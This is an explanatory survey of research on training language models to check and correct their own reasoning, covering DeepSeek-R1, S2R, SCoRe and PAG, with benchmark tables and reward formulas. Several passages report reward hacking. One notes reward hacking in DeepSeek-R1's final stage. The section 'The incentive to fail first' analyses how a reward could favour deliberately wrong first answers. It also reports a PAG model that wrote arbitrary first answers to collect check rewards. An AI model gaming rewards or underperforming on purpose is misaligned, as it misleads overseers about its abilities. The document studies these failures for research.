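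Another remedy is to improve the searches before training on them. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) starts with a search in which the model got stuck. It replaces everything after the point of failure with the next step of a known solution and lets the model continue from there. The finished text contains wrong turns that the model would plausibly take, but it makes progress toward the answer.

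### Planting errors and adding checks to plain solutions

A developer can also start with a correct solution, insert a mistake, and write the correction after it. Silver and colleagues used simple mistakes of this kind for testing, such as moving a decimal point, swapping multiplication for division, or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The developer knows where each error is, so no one has to search for it.

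*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) builds its examples from partly correct solution paths to teach a model when and where to go back. Each example covers a single step back, and the model can go back further by repeating it. One part of the training loss covers the correct portion of the path. Developers can leave the wrong step out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to make the mistake.

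*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reviews early work in which training on planted errors with corrections improved simple reasoning in very small models, with only 124 million parameters. A more basic weakness is that planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Collecting wrong attempts from the model itself solves this but requires sampling and grading many solutions. Even then, SFT on pairs of wrong and corrected answers can fail to teach correction, for reasons covered in the discussion of training second attempts.

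The other kind of edit leaves the solution correct and has a language model add checks to it. This takes little effort and works with any textbook solution. But the added checks never find an error, so a model trained only on such examples could learn that every check ends in approval. Rewriting therefore works better on source material that already contains false starts, such as the web documents that Gandhi and colleagues selected for pretraining.

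### Filtering and the mix of problems

The usual first filter for examples from any source is whether the final answer is correct. Li and colleagues compared mathematical answers with reference answers and ran programs against tests. DeepSeek-AI also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, and used rules to detect repetition.

None of these filters evaluates the checks themselves. A trace can pass even if it contains ten pointless rechecks, or a check that misses an error whose effect later cancels out. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that many reflections in current reasoning models are superficial and add computation without improving the answer. Filtering for useful checks requires measuring, as in the previous section, whether the first answer in each training example was wrong and whether the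 check changed it.

Keeping only correct traces also shifts the mix toward easy problems. Suppose a developer samples 16 traces per problem. A problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time yields about 14 correct traces, while one that it solves 10 percent of the time yields one or two. The easy problem has about nine times the weight in SFT, and its traces are less likely to contain an error worth correcting. Limiting the number of traces per problem removes most of this imbalance. Developers should look for near-identical problems before applying the limit, because each copy would otherwise count as a separate problem.

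Near-copies of test problems matter even more, because they inflate the measured improvement. DeepSeek-AI removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with an evaluation question or its reference solution, which eliminated about six million pretraining texts in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrased test questions. It also took its mathematical SFT problems and reinforcement learning prompts only from competitions held before 2023.

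Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty of problems and kept those above a set level, since earlier work had suggested that hard problems help more. DeepSeek-AI also included very easy problems. It prompted an ordinary chat model to answer questions like "1 + 1 = ?" in a few lines, so that the training data would include short reasoning. For greetings such as "hello", it left out the chain of thought. Without such examples, the model can't learn from the SFT data when a check is unnecessary.

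### Whether the examples have to be correct

To test which properties of a trace matter, Li and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct QwQ traces in different ways and trained a separate model on each version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Original traces, all with right answers | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers instead | 63.1 |
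| Reflective keywords removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters far more than its content. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training, and inserting steps from other problems left the model worse than it was before training, even though each inserted step came from a correct trace.

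The claim that content has little effect is less secure. Wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, a third of the 9.6 points gained from training. A difference of about three points could be noise, because removing 20 percent of the keywords gave a lower score (62.3) than removing half of them (65.9), and two of the four benchmarks are very small. The results therefore don't show whether wrong answers are harmless or moderately harmful. A trace with a wrong answer may also contain mostly correct steps.

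Training on the damaged traces also led the model to write self-checks that checked nothing. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92 percent of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, it used 45 times as many reflective keywords as before training but was less accurate. A self-check in a training example has to refer to something in the trace, so developers who shorten traces by cutting steps risk deleting what a check refers to.

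### How DeepSeek-R1 combined examples and reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI therefore trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages that alternated SFT with reinforcement learning.

The first stage of R1's training used a few thousand "cold-start" examples. DeepSeek-AI sampled several traces per problem from R1-Zero and kept those with right answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces using these as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-AI preferred traces that included reflection and verification, written in the first person. It says it did this mainly for the user experience, and warns that the vivid style reflects its own engineering and doesn't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

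The second stage was reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. In the third stage, DeepSeek-AI sampled new traces from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned the original base model on this collection, so what the model learned in the first round of reinforcement learning could carry over only through the sampled traces. The final stage was more reinforcement learning, with reward models for helpfulness and safety on general requests. DeepSeek-AI used the general requests only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

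| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, no examples | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| After cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| After SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, after second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

The cold-start examples made the model much better at following instructions, but its AIME score was 19 points below R1-Zero's. DeepSeek-AI attributes the lower score to the small data set. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the difference, and the large SFT stage recovered the rest. R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on some tests. It scored 88.1 percent to R1's 78.8 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and 75.8 percent to R1's 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The cold-start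 examples clearly improved readability and general usefulness, but these scores don't show that the examples improved R1's self-checks.

Researchers continued to look for better starting data in 2026. In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train small models in repeated rounds on a small amount of high-quality data, as a cheaper alternative to large-scale reinforcement learning. Qwen Pilot (2026), a group at Alibaba, warns that celebrated "aha moments" are often cherry-picked and hide messier statistics. The group also found that reasoning was noticeably more stable when the prompts for reinforcement learning resembled the model's earlier training data. Developers should therefore choose reflective examples together with the problems the model will practice on afterward.

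## Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning: a worked recipe

DeepSeek-R1's training used a very large base model and about 800,000 SFT examples. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same order, SFT and then reinforcement learning, to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 3,000 to 5,000 examples in the SFT stage and about 10,000 problems in the reinforcement learning stage. The method is simple enough to follow from raw problems to trained model, and it puts every self-check in a fixed place in the trace, which makes the effect of the checks easy to count.

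An S2R trace alternates between "solve" and "verify" actions. A solve action is a complete attempt that ends in an answer, and a verify action is a self-check that ends in a verdict on that attempt. The model tries again if the verdict is "incorrect" and stops if it is "correct". It can therefore change an answer only after a check has rejected it, which is the assumption behind the formula for the net change in accuracy.

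### From five sampled answers to one training example

Ma and colleagues started with the 12,000 training problems in MATH. The base model wrote five solutions to each problem, and the researchers used the share of right answers to sort the problems into four difficulty levels. The training examples ranged from one round of solving and checking for the easiest problems to four for the hardest.

In an invented problem, a shop raises a price by 50 percent, then cuts the new price by 50 percent, and the price is now $60. What was the original price? Suppose the model's five answers are $60, $80, $45, $80 and $60, and that two right answers out of five put the problem at the three-round level. The example then needs two wrong attempts followed by a right one. No two rounds may have the same answer, so $60 appears only once.

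| Action | Text | Included in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solve | A 50% rise and a 50% cut cancel out, so the price was $60. | No |
| Verify | Wait, let me recheck my solution. $60 plus 50% is $90, and half of that is $45, not $60. Therefore, the answer is incorrect. Let me try again. | Yes |
| Solve | 60 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 45, so the price was $45. | No |
| Verify | Wait, let me recheck my solution. $45 plus 50% is $67.50, and half of that is $33.75, not $60. Therefore, the answer is incorrect. Let me try again. | Yes |
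| Solve | Call the original price p. The price is now p × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75p, and 0.75p = 60 gives p = 80. | Yes |
| Verify | Wait, let me recheck my solution. $80 plus 50% is $120, and half of that is $60. Therefore, the answer is correct. | Yes |

The model in training generated the attempts, but GPT-4 wrote the checks, and GPT-4o reworded them to sound like natural self-checks and added the verdicts. Ma and colleagues then discarded every check whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. The remaining verdicts are therefore right, but a check may still reject a wrong answer for a bad reason.

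This produced 3,111 examples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,366 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and 4,614 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *SVSR* (2026) later applied much the same format, also with one to four rounds, to models that answer questions about images.

### Training on the checks but not on the mistakes

The last column of the table is the loss mask. Plain SFT would train the model to imitate the wrong attempts too, so S2R multiplies each action's contribution to the loss by a mask value m:

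loss = − Σ m(t) · log P(action t | problem, earlier actions)

The value is 1 for every verify action, the last solve action and the end of the trace, and 0 for all earlier solve actions. The wrong attempts remain in the context, so the model learns to write "the answer is incorrect" after an attempt like "the price was $60", but the loss doesn't train it to produce that attempt.

As a side effect of the mask, the model trains on a first attempt only in one-round examples, which come from the easiest problems. On harder problems, the solution it imitates always follows at least one failed attempt, so SFT gives it no direct practice at solving them on the first try.

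*Small Language Model Can Self-correct* (2024) had already used such a mask and gave two reasons for it. Training on wrong answers could make the model state more falsehoods. Training on whole traces would also teach it to make an error first and then correct it, when the aim is to correct errors only when they happen. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) likewise treats a model's wrong beginning as fixed context and trains only on the recovery.

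Some evidence suggests that masking is unnecessary. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes models pretrained on synthetic math problems whose solutions contained deliberate wrong steps, each followed by a marker for going back. With a 50 percent chance of an error before each step, average accuracy was 97.5 percent without masking and 97.7 percent with it, compared with 91.8 percent for models trained on error-free solutions. At that error rate, the unmasked models went back two to four times per problem, and masking reduced that number. With a 20 percent chance of an error, even unmasked models rarely went back, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

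That result may not hold for S2R, where whole attempts fail and three of the four attempts in the longest examples are wrong. Ma and colleagues do not report a run without the mask, so its effect on their scores is unknown.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was meant to establish the pattern of checking and retrying, and reinforcement learning to improve the corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had found that SFT mainly led models to change fewer right answers to wrong ones and barely increased the share of wrong answers they fixed.

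### Checking with and without solving the problem again

Language models often check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. Ma and colleagues preferred checks that use a different method, such as putting the $80 back into the price problem. Models often re-solved the problem even when told not to. GPT-4 avoided re-solving in 32 of 100 checks without that instruction and in 61 of 100 with it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 26 and 44. Ma and colleagues used a language model to filter out the checks that still re-solved the problem.

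They call the remaining checks "confirmative" verification, although these checks can also reject an answer. "Independent check" is a clearer term. The table gives their results for the first check in each trace on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems.

| Model | Kind of check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Re-solving | 87.3% | 67.0% |
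| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Independent | 77.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Re-solving | 90.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Independent | 76.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Re-solving | 91.2% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Independent | 82.8% | 68.0% |

Suppose Qwen2.5-Math-7B gets 400 of 500 first answers right. Its checks would then give these counts:

| | Re-solving | Independent |
|---|---|---|
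| Right answers accepted | 365 | 331 |
| Right answers flagged | 35 | 69 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 57 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 43 | 32 |
| Accurate verdicts in total | 422 | 399 |

Independent checks catch 11 more wrong answers but raise 34 more false alarms. If both methods repair the same share of flagged wrong answers and spoil the same share of flagged correct ones, independent checks give higher final accuracy only when the repair rate is more than about three times the spoiling rate.

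After SFT, the ratio was far from that. Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected 6.5 percent of its wrong first answers and spoiled 2.0 percent of its right ones. That works out to about 10 percent of the wrong answers it flagged and about 11 percent of the right answers it flagged. At those rates, re-solving would have produced a net gain of about three correct answers in 500. Ma and colleagues chose independent checks because the verdicts were more balanced, and they don't report final accuracy for a model trained to re-solve.

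Later checks were less reliable than first ones. Over all rounds, 61.6 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's independent verdicts were accurate, which is below both of its first-round figures. Selection may partly explain this. A trace continues only after a rejection, so a problem on which the model repeatedly rejects right answers contributes many wrong verdicts.

Re-solving can fail in two ways. If the model repeats its mistake, the answers match and it accepts a wrong answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. If the model makes a new mistake, it rejects a right answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that when a checker wrongly rejected an answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1 percent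 of the time. They also found that stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68 percent of the wrong math solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B. S2R's error recall was measured on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it may overestimate the recall of larger ones.

An independent check can accept a wrong answer if it tests too little. In one of S2R's sample traces, the problem asks for the shortest vector v whose cross product with a given vector equals another given vector, c. The model checks only whether v is perpendicular to c. That was enough to reject its first answer, and its second answer was right. But a vector twice as long as the correct one would also have passed, although it doesn't satisfy the equation.

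*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of check in a prompting method that uses mathematical tools and no training. A backward check tests the answer against the conditions of the problem, and a forward check goes through the solution claim by claim. Average accuracy over seven model settings rose from 45.6 percent to 54.4 with backward checks alone, 61.4 with forward checks alone and 65.7 with both. Most of the forward checks' lead over backward checks comes from GPT-5.4 mini with thinking turned off. Without that setting, the averages are 58.6 for backward, 59.9 for forward and 64.9 for both, so the results support combining the checks more strongly than using either one alone.

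### One reward per trace or one per action

Ma and colleagues tried two reward schemes in the reinforcement learning stage. The outcome-level scheme gives the whole trace a reward R of +1 if its last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong. To calculate the advantage, it uses a method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each trace with the other traces for the same problem:

A = R − (mean reward of the other traces)

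S2R samples four traces per problem and computes their advantages with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other three traces from each trace's reward. A right trace gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1. If only one trace is right, the other three average −1, so its advantage is +2. For each wrong trace, the other rewards are +1, −1 and −1, which average −1/3, so its advantage is −2/3. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. S2R also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model.

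The loss mask doesn't apply at this stage, so a positive advantage also makes the wrong attempts in a trace more likely. *SVR* (2026) describes a later design that leaves earlier attempts out of the reinforcement learning loss, although they still count toward the reward.

The step-level scheme, which the paper calls process-level, rewards each action separately. A solve action gets +1 if its answer is right and −1 otherwise. A verify action gets a check reward of +1 if its verdict matches the answer key and −1 otherwise. In the price trace, the two wrong attempts get −1 and the other four actions get +1.

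The baseline for each action is the average reward of all actions with the same "reward context", meaning the same sequence of earlier rewards. Checks of wrong first answers all have the context (−1), and checks of right first answers have the context (+1). A second attempt after a wrong answer and an accurate check has the context (−1, +1).

Suppose the model flags 60 percent of wrong first answers and accepts 90 percent of right ones. Leaving out the drift penalty, the advantages are:

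| First answer | Average check reward | Accurate verdict | Inaccurate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +0.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Right | +0.8 | +0.2 | −1.8 |

Catching a mistake earns four times the advantage of approving a right answer because it is less common. With separate baselines, a model gains nothing by approving everything, because all check rewards within each context are then equal. But the model can't learn to catch mistakes this way unless it sometimes flags one.

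The scheme has two weaknesses. It pools actions from different problems, so an attempt at an easy problem tends to beat the baseline even if it is no better than a typical attempt at that problem. It also scores each action only on its immediate result, so a check that catches an error earns the same reward whether or not the model then fixes it.

### Which reward worked better

The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

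| Base model | Before training | After SFT | SFT, then step-level | SFT, then outcome-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

The scores don't support Ma and colleagues' suggestion well that outcome-level rewards suit stronger models, which benefit from freedom to explore, while step-level rewards may help weaker ones. Llama had the lowest average after SFT, yet it gained the most from using the outcome-level reward instead of the step-level one. For the two Qwen models, the rewards differ by 0.1 and 0.4 points, and a single AIME problem changes the average by about 0.5. Half of Llama's 2.1-point gain comes from three problems on the AMC 2023, a 40-question contest.

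They also tried offline reinforcement learning, which takes less compute because the traces are sampled in advance rather than from the model as it changes. They conclude that step-level rewards work better than outcome-level rewards offline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did score higher with step-level rewards, by 61.6 to 61.2, but Qwen2-7B scored slightly higher with outcome-level rewards, by 44.3 to 44.1. The more useful finding is that offline training came within about a point of online training for both models.

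Which problems the model trained on made a similar difference. Offline training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 1,805 problems it solved between 10 and 70 percent of the time gave an average of 61.6, compared with 60.9 for the full set. Ma and colleagues also removed traces that continued after the model had approved a right answer, to discourage it from earning extra rewards by writing more.

The two rewards had different effects on the checks. On MATH-500, step-level training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's verdicts from 61.6 to 74.6 percent, but its error recall fell from 66.8 to 64.8 percent, so the improvement must have come from accepting more right answers. Outcome-level training raised verdict accuracy less, to 66.5 percent, but raised error recall to 70.1 percent.

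### Where the improvement came from

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 51.0 to 81.6 percent after supervised fine-tuning and to 84.4 percent after outcome-level reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues report correction rates that correspond to whole numbers of problems, so we can calculate how much the checks contributed. The totals from this calculation are two problems below the reported scores.

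| Out of 500 problems | Right first answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net effect of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 408 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| After step-level training | 410 | 11 | 6 | +5 |
| After outcome-level training | 412 | 12 | 4 | +8 |

The untrained model solved 255 problems, so SFT added about 150 right first answers, but the checks it taught reduced the number of right final answers by two. Outcome-level training added another 14 right answers, four from better first answers and ten from better checks. The checks improved as intended, but a gain of ten problems in a single run is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

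After SFT, the model had more trouble correcting errors than detecting them. It flagged about 63 of its 92 wrong first answers but corrected only six. The weaker Qwen2-7B gained more from checking. Its rates after SFT correspond to 43 wrong answers corrected and 24 right answers made wrong, a net gain of 19.

Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement was probably elicitation, meaning that training got the model to use abilities it already had. Its GSM8K score rose from 58.3 to 91.9 percent after SFT on 3,111 examples, none of them from GSM8K. A model built for mathematics is unlikely to have learned grade-school arithmetic from those examples. Other training produced similar MATH-500 scores. SFT on the same number of traces from QwQ-32B-Preview reached 80.2 percent, seven fewer correct answers than S2R's SFT stage, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 83.2 percent.

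The type of example still mattered, since SFT on the solutions supplied with MATH reached only 58.0 percent. But those solutions differ from S2R's examples in style as well as in lacking checks. SFT on the model's own correct answers with the checks removed would be a better control, but Ma and colleagues don't report it.

Results for the other models also give little reason to prefer S2R's examples to copied traces. After SFT alone, Qwen2-7B averaged 42.4 with S2R's examples and 42.0 with QwQ's, while Llama averaged 36.7 with S2R's and 39.5 with QwQ's. S2R's final models beat the copied-trace models on average in all three cases, but only the S2R models had received reinforcement learning.

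### Results outside mathematics

Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on other subjects, although its training problems were all mathematical.

| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After outcome-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 37.9 | 58.1 | 61.6 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 40.8 | 48.0 | 50.9 |
| StrategyQA (questions that combine several facts) | 61.1 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
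| MMLU-Pro STEM (science and economics) | 46.0 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

They conclude that self-verification and self-correction carry over to other subjects, but their data on the checks suggest that almost all of the gain came from better first answers. On FOLIO, the trained model flagged 29.0 percent of its wrong answers, down from 32.4 percent before reinforcement learning. On StrategyQA, 54 percent of its verdicts were accurate, even though about nine in ten of its final answers were right. The reported rates at which the model corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones imply that checking changed final accuracy by less than one percentage point on either benchmark.

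A sample trace from StrategyQA illustrates the problem. The model is asked whether you can buy chlorine at a dollar store, given that chlorine and water make household bleach and that most dollar stores sell bleach. It answers "False". In its check, it writes that this is "not necessarily incorrect", but then gives the verdict "incorrect". It answers "False" again, repeats the check word for word and rejects the answer again. On the third attempt, it answers "True" and accepts this after a check that begins with the same sentences about the same two facts.

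## Training a second attempt to correct the first

After supervised fine-tuning, S2R's mathematics model corrected only six of its 92 wrong first answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already identified two reasons why supervised fine-tuning teaches correction so poorly. They proposed SCoRe, which teaches correction with reinforcement learning alone.

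The setup has two turns. The model solves a problem and then receives a warning that the solution might contain an error, with an instruction to correct any error and rewrite the solution. This message is the same whether the first attempt was right or wrong. Unlike in S2R, the model doesn't write a verdict on its first attempt. It always makes a second attempt, and it can accept its first answer only by repeating it.

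### Why imitation falls short

Kumar and colleagues sampled two-turn traces from Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems and built SFT examples from them in two ways. STaR keeps only the traces in which the second attempt turned a wrong answer into a right one, and repeats the sampling and training three times. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong solution with a right one to the same problem and presents the right one as the correction. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the models when to leave an answer alone. The last two columns of the table are shares of all 500 test problems.

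| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

On its second attempt, the untrained model corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 79 right answers to wrong ones. STaR made this worse because every one of its training examples changed the answer. Adding examples in which both attempts were right prevented most of the new errors but also halved the number of corrections. With Pair-SFT, adding them eliminated both the new errors and the corrections. The best result was a gain of 1.8 points, or nine problems.

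The Pair-SFT model that never turned a wrong answer right is an extreme case of behavior collapse, in which training meant to teach correction produces a model that hardly ever changes its answer. Kumar and colleagues measured how much text differed between the two attempts and found that the other fine-tuned models also often made no edits, while the model before fine-tuning sometimes rewrote large parts of a solution. A likely reason is that SFT trains the model to predict the text of the second attempt, and copying the first attempt often predicts much of that text correctly.

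The other cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the mistakes the model makes later. The training data contains the original model's mistakes, but training changes the model and therefore its mistakes. Throughout training, the researchers tested a Pair-SFT model on first attempts written by the original model and on its own first attempts. It became better at correcting the original model's attempts, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own.

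Programming results show the same split. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on MBPP-R, a test of repairing faulty programs written by another model, from 47.3 to 59.8 percent. On HumanEval, where the model had to repair its own programs, its score fell from 56.1 percent on the first attempt to 54.3 percent on the second.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning also collapses

On-policy training removes the distribution shift, because the model always trains on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning with a reward for the second attempt only, both attempts improved, but the difference between them did not grow, and the model soon changed its answer much less often.

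They explain this with two strategies that can earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can learn to find and fix mistakes in its first attempt, or it can learn to solve the problems on the first attempt and then repeat the answer. The same parameters produce both attempts, so training the second also improves the first. Only the correcting strategy helps on new problems where the first attempt fails, but the reward doesn't favor it.

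The model's behavior before training probably makes it easier to learn to repeat the first answer. The untrained model changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as it changed wrong answers to right ones. Early in training, it therefore did better on average by keeping its first answer than by changing it.

### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe's first stage trains the second attempt while holding the first one in place. With r₂ equal to 1 if the second attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, the model maximizes:

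r₂ − β₂ · KL(first attempt)

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities for the first attempt have drifted from the base model's. On MATH, its weight β₂ is 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary drift penalty that applies throughout training. The model can't raise its reward much by improving the first attempt, so it has to learn to do something different in the second. The penalty is meant to keep the base model's mistakes in the first attempt so that the model can practice correcting them.

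In the second stage, the model trains on both attempts, and the second one earns a bonus for progress:

- reward for the first attempt: r₁
- reward for the second attempt: r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer, negative when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10.

A later method, *MM-ReCoder* (2026), separates the two attempts more directly while training models to write code that reproduces a chart. Its first stage samples one first attempt per image, generates several second attempts from it, and updates the model only on the second attempts. A second stage then trains the model on both attempts together.

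### What SCoRe achieved

On the 500 MATH problems, SCoRe's first attempts scored 60.0 percent and its second attempts scored 64.4 percent. The second attempts corrected 29 wrong answers and changed seven right answers to wrong ones.

The paper's abstract gives the improvement in self-correction as 15.6 points, which is the difference between the base model's loss of 11.2 and SCoRe's gain of 4.4. Nearly all of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. SCoRe had fewer mistakes left to fix, though, and the proportion it fixed rose from about 10 to 14.5 percent.

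In programming, by contrast, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers. After SCoRe training on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 52.4 percent on its first attempt at HumanEval and 64.6 percent on its second. Before training, it had gone from 53.7 to 56.7 percent. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the trained model corrected 25 programs and broke five that had been right, compared with 13 and eight before training.

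The researchers then removed parts of the method and retrained on MATH.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

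The clearest result is that training on single attempts doesn't teach a model to correct itself. The model trained this way had the best first attempts in the table but solved 12 fewer problems after revising its answers. The evidence for the individual parts of the method is weaker. Out of 500 problems, the model got nine fewer right on its second attempt without the bonus, and 15 fewer without the first stage.

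SCoRe's accuracy rose slightly further when the model revised its answer more than once, then leveled off. Correction also made majority voting more effective. With 32 solutions per problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent attempts and by 10.5 points when half were corrections.

### The incentive to fail first

The bonus could also reward a deliberately poor first attempt. The totals below are not in the paper, but they follow from its formula.

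| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for first | Reward for second | Total | Total at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 + α | 1 + α | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −α | 1 − α | −9 |

When α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a correct one gets a higher total reward than two correct answers. A model that can already solve a problem could therefore increase its total reward by writing a wrong answer first.

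The main restraint is how SCoRe assigns credit. Each attempt is credited only with its own reward, so the first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever happens afterward. The incentive returns if the first attempt also receives a share γ of the second attempt's reward. Its return is then:

r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)] = (1 − γα)·r₁ + γ(1 + α)·r₂

A right first answer now lowers the return if γα is greater than 1. At α = 10, any γ above 0.1 is enough. Kumar and colleagues tested γ = 0.8, but with α = 1, so a right first answer still raised the return. The model collapsed into repeating itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen when a right first answer lowers the return.

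Separate credit also changes what the bonus does. With the bonus, the second attempt's reward is (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁, and r₁ is already fixed when the model writes that attempt. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as multiplying r₂ by 1 + α, or 11. It makes second attempts matter much more than first attempts, and more than the drift penalty, but it doesn't favor fixing a wrong answer over keeping a right one.

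First-attempt accuracy gives no sign that SCoRe models failed on purpose. On MATH, it rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent, and it also reached 60.0 percent in the run without the bonus. On HumanEval, it fell by 1.3 points, or two problems. A model could have improved at mathematics while deliberately failing a few first attempts, but the identical MATH score without the bonus makes it unlikely that this happened often.

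Models exploit this kind of incentive when credit reaches the first attempt. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer, check the answer and revise it if necessary. In one experiment, they removed the reward for the first answer and passed the reward for an accurate check back to that answer. They report that the model began to write arbitrary first answers, collected the check reward by calling them wrong, and then solved the problem on the second attempt. This doesn't fit their report that error recall fell to zero, because a model that calls nearly every answer wrong should have a recall close to one.

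A different set of rewards can remove the incentive to fail first, even when credit is shared. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), a model answers a question, argues against its own answer, rules on that argument and answers again. A right first answer earns 1, an accurate ruling earns 0.4 and a right final answer earns 1, or 2 if the first answer and the opposing one were both wrong. Failing first therefore gains nothing, because a wrong first answer followed by a right one earns at most 2.4, the same as two right answers and an accurate ruling.

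Abbasloo and Cheng also reran SCoRe and tested whether the trained model would keep its answers when another model argued for different ones. It gave up right answers about as often as the base model did. Learning to keep right answers after SCoRe's fixed instruction may therefore not help a model keep them when it faces a specific counterargument.

### Revising only after a failed check

PAG, short for "Policy as Generative Verifier", adds an explicit check between SCoRe's two attempts. The model reviews its first answer, ends the review with a verdict, and writes a second attempt only if the verdict is "wrong". Jiang and colleagues reward each attempt for being right and each check for being accurate. They also use the progress bonus, with α = 1. Training starts from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, without SFT on corrections or a separate first stage.

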